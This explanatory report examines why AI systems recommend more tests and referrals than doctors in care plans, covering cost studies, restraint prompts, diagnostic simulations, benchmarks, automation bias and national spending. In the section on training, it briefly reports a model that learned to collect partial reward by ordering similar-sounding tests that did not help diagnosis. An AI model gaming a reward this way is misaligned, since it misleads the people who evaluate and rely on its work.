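These were all recommended preventive services, so the longer lists weren't necessarily excessive. But the result suggests that a model can respond sensibly to a limit mentioned in the prompt. The cost study's systems also recommended much less when the prompt asked for restraint. The models in the diabetes experiment responded poorly when told how bad each kind of error was, perhaps because medical writing often discusses short appointments but very rarely describes a miss as 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Those models were also older and had to answer in one word, so the difference may have nothing to do with the kind of limit.

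### A request for a complete plan

An AI system may add tests because it is following a template, without doing anything like weighing benefit against harm. Many care plans have a section for laboratory tests, and filling it takes only a few more words. Consistent with this explanation, Stanford Health Policy describes the testing that the systems added as often "a boilerplate panel", meaning a standard list that could go into almost any plan.

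The contrast between the two October studies also supports this explanation, since one was about named tests and the other was about whole plans. But open-ended requests can't be the only cause, because the models in *Sense and Sensitivity* also escalated needlessly on yes-or-no questions.

A template also explains extra blood tests better than extra referrals, because a referral has to match the complaint. For example, a doctor would refer a patient with a rash to a dermatologist and one with a murmur to a cardiologist. This limits the explanation, since referrals made up slightly more than half of the extra cost.

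### Is this defensive medicine?

The cost study likened the AI plans to defensive medicine, TechTarget reports. The two look alike in that both involve routine tests and referrals for patients who probably don't need them, and both make sense if missing a disease is much worse than looking for one that isn't there.

Fear of a lawsuit fits easily into the threshold model. A frightened doctor adds a private benefit, L, to the patient's benefit, because ordering the test offers protection from blame if the patient turns out to be ill. The threshold becomes

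H ÷ (H + B + L).

If B is 19 times H and L is 80 times H, adding L lowers the threshold from 5% to 1%. A doctor who had no fear of lawsuits but thought the test was worth 99 times H to an ill patient would also have a 1% threshold and would order the same tests. The resemblance between AI plans and those of defensive doctors is therefore weak evidence that they have the same cause.

Fear may be one reason doctors order extra tests. *Comparison of accusations against physicians and the practice of defensive medicine*, a study from Egypt, found more defensive testing and treatment among doctors who worried about the cost of legal claims or about angry patients and families. Doctors with workplace insurance against such claims did less of it. These are only associations, but they are consistent with fear being part of the cause. An AI system would not share these fears, since it has no money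 to lose and does not have to face angry families.

Fear could still have an indirect effect if models learn from the notes of defensive doctors, but copying those doctors would explain very little of the gap. In the hospital study by Rothberg and colleagues, orders that were at least partly defensive made up 13% of costs. If that share also applied to the doctors in the cost study, about $13 of their $97 would be defensive. A system that copied them exactly would have the same $97 in costs, including the $13. Defensive habits could account for the whole gap only if the systems had multiplied that $13 about 18 times.

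Companies that make AI systems may also fear that their chatbot will become known for missing a cancer, and could train it to recommend too many tests instead. Their legal risk is unclear, because Owens and Bettelheim report that legal experts consider existing malpractice and product liability law impractical for failures of AI systems. This explanation is speculation too, since it can't be checked without access to companies' training decisions.

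Changing malpractice law is a common proposal for reducing defensive medicine among doctors. Even if that made doctors less afraid of being sued, an AI system would keep giving the same advice about the same note unless its maker retrained it or someone changed the prompt.

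## Can AI systems be made more sparing without missing illness?

Changing the prompt is much easier than retraining a model, and the *NEJM AI* researchers tried it. When given no instruction about cost, the general-purpose systems produced plans that cost 3.2 times the doctors' $97 a visit. Yesil reports the results of two prompts that asked for restraint.

| Prompt | AI cost ÷ doctors' cost | Approximate cost per visit | Share of the $217 gap removed |
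|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of cost | 3.2 | $314 | none |
| "Cost-aware" | 2.5 | $243 | a third |
| "Parsimonious-but-safe" | 1.4 | $136 | four-fifths |

When asked firmly, the systems wrote much shorter plans than they do by default. A mild request had fairly little effect.

News reports describe the firm prompt differently, and its exact wording matters. Yesil's label includes a demand for safety, while TechTarget says the prompt asked the systems to be extremely unwilling to spend money and doesn't mention safety. Neither quotes the prompt. A system following the instruction TechTarget describes might skip a scan the patient needs because it is expensive. If TechTarget's description is closer, the 1.4 figure shows how much a prompt can change these systems' behavior, but it is a poor guide to how a hospital should instruct them.

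Neither of these reports, nor Stanford Health Policy's, mentions any check on whether the systems kept the needed tests. This is a large gap. Nearly a fifth of the AI plans, about 40 in 200, included something needed that the doctor had omitted. The firm prompt removed 82% of the extra cost. If the systems had cut the extra items at random, only about seven of those 40 additions would remain, whereas all 40 would remain if they had cut only unnecessary items. The average cost could be $136 in both cases.

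The systems could also have dropped tests that the doctors did order. The doctors' testing was concentrated in a third of the visits. A system that gave every patient the same small set of blood tests could have a low average cost and still leave out the scans that a few patients needed. The researchers could check this with the plans they already have, by counting how many of the doctors' tests, and how many of the useful catches, remain under the firm prompt.

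### Fewer tests or better-chosen tests

In the threshold model, telling an AI system to be sparing raises the level of risk at which it recommends a test. This removes needless tests, but also some needed ones, unless the system can tell perfectly which patients need testing.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients need a certain test. A system scores how much each patient seems to need it and recommends the test for those who score above a cut-off. Scores follow a bell curve both for patients who need the test and for those who don't. The two curves have the same spread, but the average is 1.5 standard deviations higher for patients who need the test. The cut-offs in the table are 0, 1 and 2 standard deviations above the average for patients who don't need it.

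| Cut-off | Needed tests recommended | Needed tests missed | Needless tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 47 | 3 | 475 |
| Middle | 35 | 15 | 151 |
| High | 15 | 35 | 22 |

The best cut-off depends on how bad a miss is compared with a needless test. If one miss is as bad as four needless tests, the high cut-off does the least harm. Its 35 misses and 22 needless tests are as bad as 162 needless tests (4 × 35 + 22), compared with 211 for the middle cut-off and 487 for the low one. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a needless test, the middle cut-off is best, and if it is 99 times as bad, the low one is. So a system that recommends 475 needless tests isn't necessarily badly designed, although it would be if the disease could safely wait.

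Simply telling a system to spend less mostly moves it from one row of the table to another. To miss only three patients while ordering 151 needless tests, the system would have to separate the two groups better, with average scores 2.5 standard deviations apart instead of 1.5. It might do this by asking more questions or waiting for one result before ordering the next test, or through training.

### Telling a model how long the visit is

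Avnat and colleagues tried a different kind of instruction in their study of preventive care. They showed seven models doctors' ratings of each preventive service for two invented patients, and asked the models to revise the ratings. One prompt contained only the ratings, another added the length of the visit, and the last also gave the number of services the doctors had favoured.

The models were most selective when the prompt added only the length of the visit. For the 40-minute appointment, they favoured about 10 services for the first patient and 7 for the second, and the estimated gain in life per service was 0.08 and 0.24 years higher than for the doctors' choices. For the shorter visit, they favoured four or five services, and the gain per service was 0.23 and 0.04 years lower than the doctors'. Stating the time limit therefore helped a little in the longer visit but not in the shorter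 one, where the doctors had already been forced to choose.

Even the improvement is hard to interpret, because gain per service goes up whenever a model drops a service of below-average value, including one that would have helped the patient. A model could get the best possible score by recommending only the most valuable service. In the original survey, the first patient's list for the short visit had a higher gain per service than the list for the long one. But if the gains simply added up, which they probably don't quite, the short visit's total would be about 6 years, compared with about 13 for the long visit.

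The list contained only recommended services, so the experiment also can't show whether a model told to be selective would drop unnecessary diagnostic tests and keep the needed ones.

### Ordering tests step by step

Before seeing any results, the systems in the cost study had to list every test that might be needed. A doctor can order one test, read the result and decide that the others aren't worth doing.

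*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes a simulation of this process built from 304 difficult teaching cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The player, a doctor or an AI system, begins with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis.

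A language model called the gatekeeper holds the full case file and reveals only what the player asks for. If the player orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, the gatekeeper generates a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the player was on the wrong track. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's responses and flagged eight as possibly problematic, none of which revealed the diagnosis. Another model scores the player's final diagnosis on a scale that physicians wrote.

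In the simulation, each visit (a round of questions and examination) costs $300, and test prices come from a large US health system's 2023 price list. These costs can't be compared directly with the Medicare prices in the *NEJM AI* study.

Microsoft's own player is the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO, in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. The panel works in rounds:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding.
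- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them.
- Dr. Challenger argues against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could prove it wrong.
- Dr. Stewardship looks for cheaper tests that would give the same information, and vetoes expensive ones that are unlikely to reveal much.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

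The panel then agrees on whether to ask questions, order tests or give a diagnosis. In the budgeted version, it also gets the estimated price of each test and the total so far, and can drop a test before ordering it.

| Player | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 as a panel, lower-cost configuration | 79.9% | $2,396 |
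| o3 as a panel, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several o3 panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

OpenAI's o3, a model released in 2025, spent 2.6 times as much as the physicians when used alone, similar to the cost study's result. The panel's lower-cost configuration spent 69% less than o3 alone and was slightly more accurate. So at least in these cases, most of what o3 spent on tests wasn't needed to reach the diagnosis.

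Some of the savings came from asking questions before ordering tests, as one case shows. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain MRI and a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests. The patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed the diagnosis, for a total cost of $795.

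Waiting for each result before ordering the next test also saved money. Nori and colleagues compared a panel that could order several tests at once with one that ordered them one at a time. Both were right in 83.9% of the 56 cases compared, but the cost was $5,084 with batched tests and $3,991 with single tests. A real patient might prefer the batch, since giving blood once is easier than coming back three times.

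The comparison between o3 and the panel is weakened, though, by the prompt for o3 alone, which never mentioned cost and told the model to "ask for enough questions and tests to reach a diagnosis". In the *NEJM AI* study, the firm prompt removed most of the excess testing. A sentence about cost might also have given o3 alone some of the panel's savings, but the published results include no such comparison.

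Among the models working alone, those that spent more tended to be more accurate. Nori and colleagues describe the weaker models' savings as a false economy, because those models considered fewer possible diseases and so never ordered the tests that would have found them. Going from the $2,396 version of the panel to the combined panels cost $4,788 more per case and produced about 17 more correct diagnoses among the 304 cases, or roughly $85,000 for each additional diagnosis. That could be worth paying to find a curable cancer, but a waste for a disease that would have become obvious a week later.

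#### The physicians and the patients

The comparison with physicians is much less informative than the one between o3 and the panel. Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians from the US and UK, 17 in primary care and the others hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. The physicians worked on only the 56 most recent cases, while the AI figures in the table cover all 304. The researchers also barred them from using search engines, AI systems and other outside resources, because the answers were online. In practice, a family doctor with a baffling patient would look things up, ask a colleague or refer the patient to a specialist. The physicians scored 19.9% under those rules, and the best of them got 41% right, but these results are very weak evidence of how often doctors are wrong in ordinary practice.

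The choice of patients matters even more for over-testing. Every patient in the simulation has a disease worth finding, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the panel would order tests for people who are healthy or have a minor complaint that would clear up by itself. The player also can't choose to wait and see what happens. A system that is excellent at choosing tests for a rare disease could still order an unnecessary test for someone with a cold.

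### Training a model to choose tests

A company could also train the model itself to be sparing with tests. The main model in *MedAction* learned by copying good examples of step-by-step diagnosis. In a later extension, the researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model works through many cases and training strengthens behaviour that scores well. They turned 2,896 published case reports into simulated patients and let the model order one test per turn, for up to eight turns.

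The score determines what such a model learns. A correct final diagnosis earned 1 point, and good test choices could add up to 0.4. There were also small adjustments for repeated tests and for the format of the answer. The score for tests was

useful tests ordered ÷ all tests that the model ordered or the case report mentioned.

A test counted as useful if it appeared in the case report and the model's leading diagnosis was no further from the truth after the result came back. If a report mentions five tests and the model orders two of them, both useful, it scores 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4. If it also orders three tests that aren't in the report, it scores 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25. The extra tests lower the score by 0.15 points, which is small compared with the full point for a correct diagnosis. The score doesn't include the price of tests.

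The researchers then estimated the cost of the tests on 100 cases of rare disease, using Medicare fees.

| Model | Average turns | Cost per case | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, before training | 3.02 | $841 | 46% |
| o3-mini | 4.12 | $1,162 | 62% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, after training | 4.14 | $1,011 | 70% |

The trained model cost 13% less per case than OpenAI's o3-mini and was right more often, but it cost 20% more than it had before training. The untrained model cost less partly because it stopped early, often with the wrong answer. The extra $170 per case came with 24 more correct diagnoses per 100 patients, or about $700 per additional correct diagnosis, though some of the improvement may come from reading the results better. Under-testing was probably a bigger problem for this model than over-testing, and a prompt that told it to spend less could have made the under-testing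 worse.

Training can also produce reflexive testing like that in the cost study. When trained without a setting that encouraged varied behaviour, the model in *MedAction* tended to fall back on a few generic templates and order the same common panels whatever the patient's complaint. Reinforcement learning may therefore explain the usual panel in the AI care plans, but nobody has shown that it does. The researchers also tried giving partial credit for tests that resembled those in the case report, and the model learned to collect it by ordering similar-sounding tests that did not help with the diagnosis.

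The evidence on needless tests is better for the main *MedAction* model, which learned from examples. A clinician reviewed its work on 100 cases alongside that of o3-mini and the model it was built from, without knowing which was which. The clinician judged 18.4% of its tests redundant, compared with 35.8% for o3-mini and 49.1% for the original model. Its diagnoses were also the most accurate of the three. Training seems to have reduced both kinds of mistake at once, which a change of threshold can't do. However, this was only one clinician's opinion, and the patients again had rare diseases that justified a lot of testing.

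### Scoring both mistakes

Developers tend to improve whatever a benchmark measures, so a benchmark for care plans has to count needless tests as well as missed ones.

*MedAction* measures over-ordering and under-ordering separately. Precision is the share of the tests a model ordered that also appear in the case report, so it falls when the model orders too many. Recall is the share of the case report's tests that the model ordered, so it falls when the model orders too few. On 300 hard cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the lowest precision of any model listed, at 0.42, but also the highest recall, at 0.60, and the most correct diagnoses, at 82%. The model trained by reinforcement learning had a precision of 0.62, a recall of 0.48 and 73% correct diagnoses.

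Precision is also a rough measure of waste, because case reports leave out many reasonable tests. A routine kidney test before a scan may count as a mistake only because the doctor did not mention it in the report.

It matters how a benchmark combines the two measures. Imagine a system that orders only one test, the most obvious one, for a patient who needs ten. Its precision is 1.0 and its recall is 0.1, for an average of 0.55. A system with 0.5 on both would have a lower average, although it finds five of the ten. The usual remedy, which *MedAction* uses, is the F1 score:

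2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

This gives the first system 0.18 and the second 0.5. Medical Economics describes a measure of clinical reasoning that similarly penalises uneven performance, which an average can hide.

But F1 treats a missed test and a needless one as equally serious, which they seldom are. Missing a scan for a stroke matters far more than ordering an unnecessary cholesterol test, while a needless biopsy may matter more than a thyroid test done a month late. A benchmark for care plans should therefore weight each mistake by the harm it could do, and report missed and needless tests separately so that hospitals with different priorities can apply their own weights. It also needs to include many patients who should go home without a test, and to let the system recommend waiting.

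The *Annals* study already did part of this by pairing patients who needed a test with similar patients who did not. Its models wrongly advised against necessary care in only 0.6% of cases, but nobody had told them to save money. Researchers could rerun the same scenarios on the same models with the firm prompt from the cost study. If needless recommendations fell from 5.4% and the 0.6% barely changed, the prompt would be removing mostly unnecessary tests. If the 0.6% rose to 5%, then among 1,000 patients of whom 50 needed the test, the number wrongly advised against it would rise from less than one to two or three.

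## Do doctors and patients act on the extra recommendations?

The $217 gap in the *NEJM AI* study would add to actual spending only if doctors ordered the tests that AI systems recommend or patients arranged them. If doctors followed only the useful recommendations, AI systems could improve care at little cost. Several research teams have studied how clinicians use an AI system, but most measured diagnoses or the quality of written answers, and very few counted tests.

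### Trials that could not detect extra testing

*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, published in 2025, was a randomised trial of management decisions, which include what tests to order. The researchers gave half of 92 physicians GPT-4 alongside their usual references, and the other half only the references. The physicians worked through up to five written cases based on real patients, receiving new facts in stages. The GPT-4 group scored 43.0% on the experts' marking scheme, against 35.7% for the others, and took about two minutes longer per case.

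But the graders didn't deduct points for bad answers. If GPT-4 suggested ten tests and three were useful, a physician who copied all ten could earn as many points as one who picked out the three. Longer answers tended to score higher, and the GPT-4 group's adjusted lead fell from 6.5 points to 3.7 after also accounting for length. The results don't include a count of tests, so they can't show whether GPT-4 led physicians to order more.

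*Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025) quotes Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, as saying that management decisions "may have no right answer". This makes needless tests harder to score than wrong diagnoses, which a grader can check against a known answer. Before marking a blood test as needless, the grader has to decide how cautious a doctor should be.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an assistant that listens to a consultation and displays possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to do. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The doctors named the right disease among their top three diagnoses in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. In the consultations without it, they could not look anything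 up. One of the three researchers works for Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

The simulation provided no laboratory tests or scans, even on request, so test ordering could not be measured. The assistant could still affect testing in practice, because the diagnoses a doctor is considering at the end of a visit determine what to test for next. A better list of diagnoses might lead the doctor straight to the right test or add more diseases to rule out.

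A randomised trial in Kenya tested an AI tool, AI Consult, with 9,691 patients at 16 Penda Health clinics, epocrates reports. The tool checked each note as the clinician typed it and flagged possible problems, and the clinician chose what to adopt. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group, which is not a significant difference. ReachMD reports that antibiotic-related costs were lower with the tool, so AI advice doesn't increase every kind of spending. Neither account gives the number of tests the clinicians ordered.

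*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an earlier study of 39,849 visits to Penda clinics, found that clinicians with the tool were less likely to leave out key investigations. This doesn't show whether they also ordered more unnecessary tests.

Michigan Public (2026) describes one referral that the tool prompted. Njeri, a clinician in Nairobi, heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says she would have missed it "on any other day". Referrals made up more than half of the extra cost in the *NEJM AI* study, and this case shows how valuable one can be. But journalists choose stories that end with a discovery and leave out the referrals that found nothing.

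The virtual urgent care study, in which evaluators rated an AI system's advice above the physicians', doesn't show how doctors respond to such advice. The physicians had access to the AI system's recommendations but may not have looked at them, according to *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025). A physician whose plan differed from the AI system's may have rejected its advice or never read it.

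### The study that counted tests

In the Nigerian study by Abaluck and colleagues, 21 health workers, who have a three-year diploma and are not doctors, saw 660 patients. After reading the AI system's feedback, they changed the tests in 33% of their plans, the prescriptions in 54% and the diagnoses in 41%.

The table gives the share of patients whose plan included each test, with the plans of the clinics' own physicians for comparison.

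| | Malaria | Urinary tract infection | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health workers before AI feedback | 54.4% | 7.6% | 9.1% |
| Health workers after AI feedback | 50.4% | 11.6% | 14.5% |
| Physicians who saw the same patients | 24.0% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Patients with symptoms and an abnormal result | 2.6% | 4.2% | 10.9% |

The feedback moved malaria testing slightly closer to the physicians' level but moved use of the other two tests further from it. The health workers dropped 31 malaria tests and added 42 of the other tests, but only two of the added tests were positive. One of the dropped malaria tests would have been positive. The AI system had advised confirming a positive result before treating, but the health worker mistakenly deleted the test and kept the drug.

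Some of the extra testing may have been worthwhile. The 15 added urine tests cost about 50 cents each, or $7.50 in total, and found one infection. But the number of tests the physicians judged unlikely to be useful also rose after the feedback, from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

The system behind these results used a prompt that the researchers had developed over many trials to produce short answers that did not rely on excessive laboratory testing. That prompt is therefore closer to the sparing prompts in the cost study than to the default, and a system without such a prompt might have added more testing.

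The health workers followed about a third of the system's suggestions, which averaged 3.8 per patient. If American doctors accepted a third of the extra care in the cost study, measured by price, the gap would shrink from $217 to about $72 a visit.

That would be good news if the doctors chose the right third. In Nigeria, the health workers hardly chose at all when it came to tests. They followed 48% of the test suggestions that would have brought their plans closer to the physician's and 45% of those that would have taken them further away. A filter that close to random lowers the cost of the advice, but it throws out the useful catches at almost the same rate as the needless tests. (Abaluck and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5, to sort the suggestions, so the small difference between 48% and 45% may not mean much.)

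The health workers said the feedback helped them give better care in 95% of visits, and they reported an error in only 0.5%. Having to explain each error in writing may have discouraged them from reporting more, but a hospital that judged such a system by asking its staff would overestimate how well it worked.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to doctors. The health workers had much less training, and for ethical reasons they didn't order any of the tests in their plans. Every patient went on to see a physician. Nobody had to pay for a test, wait for its result or explain it to a worried patient, and having to do so might make a clinician more selective.

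### Automation bias

People may accept a machine's advice without checking it enough, even when they have information that contradicts it. Researchers call this automation bias. They first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning.

The review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

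A 2026 trial suggests that AI's errors can mislead even doctors who have had training in AI. In the trial, described in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT if they wished, and about 70% did. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either sound suggestions or ones with serious errors planted in them. Those assigned the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

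*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that an AI system made physicians more accurate on average but also misled them. The 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease without knowing that some of the AI system's answers were wrong. Both effects can occur together because a system that is usually right will correct more mistakes than it causes.

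Researchers also have to allow for mistakes that doctors would have made anyway. In the Spanish simulation, doctors who could see the assistant's wrong suggestions agreed with them 55.8% of the time, but doctors who could not see them still made the same mistakes 38.8% of the time. The suggestions account for at most the 17-point difference, and Cusacovich and colleagues could not rule out that this was due to chance.

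Some doctors catch an AI system's errors. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that general cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of the responses from AMIE, Google's medical AI system. Cardiologists supervising AMIE usually spotted the fabrications. One was a feature of the heart that AMIE described but the scan report did not mention.

A doctor can find that kind of error by checking the record. A needless thyroid test is harder to catch because nothing in the record contradicts it, and a doctor who is unsure can order it to be safe. A doctor who fears a lawsuit has a further reason to agree, since ignoring a written recommendation would look bad if the patient turned out to be ill. Automation bias could therefore plausibly lead to over-testing, but these experiments planted wrong ratings and flawed reasoning, so they don't measure how readily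 doctors accept a test that is merely unnecessary.

Timing seems to matter too. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians deferred more to an AI system when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. The Nigerian health workers wrote their own plans first, so doctors who find an AI plan already in a patient's record might well follow more than a third of it.

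### Doctors steer the AI system as well

Clinicians also influence the models. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, in 21 configurations, on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model first answered alone, then saw the same case with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and an instruction to do its own analysis.

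The models drew heavily on the clinician's input. At least three of the clinician's next steps appeared in 20.3% of the models' independent answers and in 53.8% of the answers they gave after seeing that input. An expert's input made the models 20.4 percentage points more likely to include the correct diagnosis, partly because they copied it from the expert's list. A mistaken clinician's input made them 5.4 points less likely to include it.

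The models also repeated harmful suggestions, and did so more often when the potential harm was milder. On average, they repeated 58.4% of the steps that could cause mild harm and 32.1% of those that could cause death. Most unnecessary tests would presumably fall into the mild category. So a doctor who mentions an unnecessary scan to a chatbot has a good chance of seeing it in the chatbot's plan, and may mistake this for an independent second opinion.

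Doctors could also influence the systems' recommendations. The systems in the cost study wrote their plans without seeing what the doctor intended. A doctor who tells the system "no tests for now, come back in two weeks" might get a shorter list than the study's average. But Lopez and colleagues measured whether models picked up the clinician's ideas, not whether they dropped their own, so a model might add the return visit and still recommend the blood tests.

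Running the same question 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the answers cut the echoing of mildly harmful steps from 58.4% to 21.8%. This would probably do little to filter out the usual blood panel, though, because a test that a model proposes almost every time would still appear in more than half of the answers.

### What patients do with the advice

Patients can act on some of the extra recommendations without a doctor. The usual panel consists of blood tests, which commercial laboratories in many places sell directly to the public. Scans and specialist referrals generally need a doctor's agreement.

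In a February 2026 survey cited by Hi-News.ru, 20.9% of respondents said they would definitely take additional tests if an AI system advised it, and about a quarter already used AI systems to plan which tests to have. The survey comes from Invitro, a Russian company that sells laboratory tests and so profits when people take more of them. Hi-News.ru doesn't say how Invitro found its respondents. If they were its own customers, they were already used to paying for tests. People who say they would take a test also often don't take it. The survey suggests that some people would follow such advice, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how many do. An independent survey of which tests people had taken on a chatbot's advice would be much more useful.

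Other patients take the advice to their doctor. *More than Decision Support* (2026), a diary study, found that patients used chatbots before appointments to analyse their condition and identify warning signs. What they learned helped them discuss and shape the treatment plan during appointments instead of just accepting it. This doesn't necessarily lead to more care. One participant's chatbot set out the pros and cons of three kinds of surgery, and a patient who understands the drawbacks of an operation may decide against it. A diary study can't show how often these discussions lead to an extra test.

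The Dutch trial of watchful waiting suggests that a doctor can refuse a test without losing the patient's goodwill. But the trial took place long before chatbots, and its patients did not arrive with a list of five tests and a fluent explanation of why they needed each one.

Patients may also misunderstand good advice or leave out facts the chatbot needs to give it. Lopez and colleagues cite research in which AI help did not make members of the public better at identifying a condition or choosing where to seek care, even though the models did well on their own. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji comments on a trial of this kind and advises patients not to use publicly available chatbots for diagnosis or for deciding how urgently they need care.

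As a compromise, Hi-News.ru suggests that patients ask a chatbot what to say to their doctor to find out whether tests are needed, instead of asking it which tests to take. This makes sense given how much the wording of a request affected the systems in the cost study, although nobody seems to have tested this particular wording.

### Who should decide?

Dvir Aran, who led the *NEJM AI* study, told Stanford Health Policy that AI systems "offer suggestions, not plans of care". The researchers want the clinician who has seen the patient to make the decision. TechTarget quotes them calling this clinician a "learned intermediary", a term from American product liability law. Under that law, a drug company can usually meet its duty to warn patients by informing the doctor, who knows the patient and decides whether to prescribe the drug. The researchers see a similar role for doctors who use AI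 systems.

The 2026 NEJM AI cost study can't show how well clinicians would screen an AI's suggestions, because no clinician in it read an AI plan. The health workers in Nigeria left out about two-thirds of the suggestions, but they weren't much good at telling which ones to leave out.

The results for physicians in Nigeria support the researchers' view more strongly. The physicians planned fewer than half as many malaria tests as the health workers and about half as many tests for urinary tract infections and anaemia, yet they missed hardly any more illness. They missed malaria in 1.0% of patients, compared with 0.3% for the health workers before AI feedback. The figures for urinary tract infections were 3.4% and 3.7%, and for anaemia both were 10.0%. A well-trained clinician who has examined the patient can evidently do without many tests, at least for these conditions.

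Such a clinician also gives the AI system better information. When Abaluck and colleagues reran the system with the physician's account of each patient's symptoms and examination instead of the health worker's, the share of test suggestions that agreed better with the physician's plan rose from 40% to 49%. But 44% of the suggestions still led away from the physician's plan, so better notes alone would not make the doctor's judgement unnecessary.

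An August 2026 essay in *JAMA* raises the opposite possibility, that a doctor's supervision will sometimes make an AI system less accurate. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) contrasts this with the American College of Physicians' position that AI should support physicians' judgement, not displace it. The GPT-4 trial gives the essay some support. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7% and physicians using it scored 43.0%, so the trial detected no benefit from adding physicians. But GPT-4 produced only 25 answers on its own, and the true difference could plausibly be 7 points or more in either direction.

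Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists "cost-conscious test selection" among the tasks that language models reportedly do better than physicians. It also mentions an AI "diagnostic orchestrator" that improved accuracy at lower cost. That result comes from Microsoft's simulation, in which every patient had a disease worth finding. A health service would need evidence that an AI system can tell when a patient needs no tests before letting it order tests by itself. That evidence would have to come from patients like the 133 in the cost study whose doctors ordered none.

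## What could it do to health spending?

Goldhaber-Fiebert told Stanford Health Policy that if people followed the AI systems' advice at scale, "it would add substantial cost to the health system". The amount depends on how many visits involve an AI system, how much of the advice people follow, and who gains or loses money when they follow it.

### From one visit to a whole country

The AI plans cost an extra $216 per visit, which would add up to $216 million over a million visits if doctors followed every recommendation. If doctors ordered only a quarter of the extra care, measured by price, the total would be $54 million.

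The US National Center for Health Statistics estimated that Americans made about a billion visits to doctors' offices in 2019. For that many visits, the totals would be $216 billion and $54 billion a year. Both figures are illustrations, since doctors don't use an AI plan at every visit. The full calculation is

visits × share of visits with an AI plan × share of the extra care followed × extra cost per visit.

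| Share of a billion visits with an AI plan | All extra care followed | A quarter followed | All followed, with the firm prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $22 billion | $5 billion | $4 billion |
| 50% | $108 billion | $27 billion | $19 billion |
| 100% | $216 billion | $54 billion | $39 billion |

With the firm prompt, which included instructions to show restraint, the gap was only about $39 a visit. Switching to that prompt would save more money than persuading doctors to ignore three-quarters of the extra advice.

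The United States spends more than $5 trillion a year on health, so $216 billion would be about 4% of the total and $54 billion about 1%. AJMC reports that national health spending has been growing by about 7% a year, or roughly $350 billion. The largest figure in the table equals about seven months of that growth.

Spending is very unlikely to ever rise by the full $216 billion, because there aren't enough specialists. Referrals make up $111 of the extra cost per visit. If a specialist visit costs $150, that is about three extra referrals for every four visits, or 740 million more specialist visits a year. Americans make only about a billion office visits a year to doctors of every kind, so many referred patients would have to wait or go without.

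The calculation also treats every visit as if the patient had never been tested. Americans averaged about three office visits in 2019, and a patient whose cholesterol was normal in March doesn't need another test in May. If the extra care came at only one visit in three, the totals would fall to $72 billion and $18 billion.

### What the sum leaves out

Including some of the missing costs would raise the total. The AI plans contained 0.55 more new medicines per visit, which would mean 550 million more prescriptions over a billion visits. These would cost $5.5 billion at $10 each, or $110 billion at $200 each. Follow-up care prompted by stray results would add more.

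Private insurers' prices would also raise the total. *Why AI is good for our health but may hurt our wallets* (2024) cites a finding that private insurers paid about 2.8 times as much as the US public programmes for an AI test for diabetic eye disease. That ratio comes from one unusual test, so it can't be applied to blood counts. But if private insurers covered half of all visits and paid twice the Medicare rate, the $216 billion would become $324 billion.

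Some of the extra tests would lower the total by finding an illness early enough to save money on treatment. If doctors ordered a quarter of the extra care, it would cost $54,000 per 1,000 visits, so preventing one illness that costs $54,000 to treat would pay for it. If they ordered all of it, the tests would have to prevent four such illnesses. Early detection can also raise spending, because patients get treated for diseases they didn't know they had, though that treatment may be worth the money.

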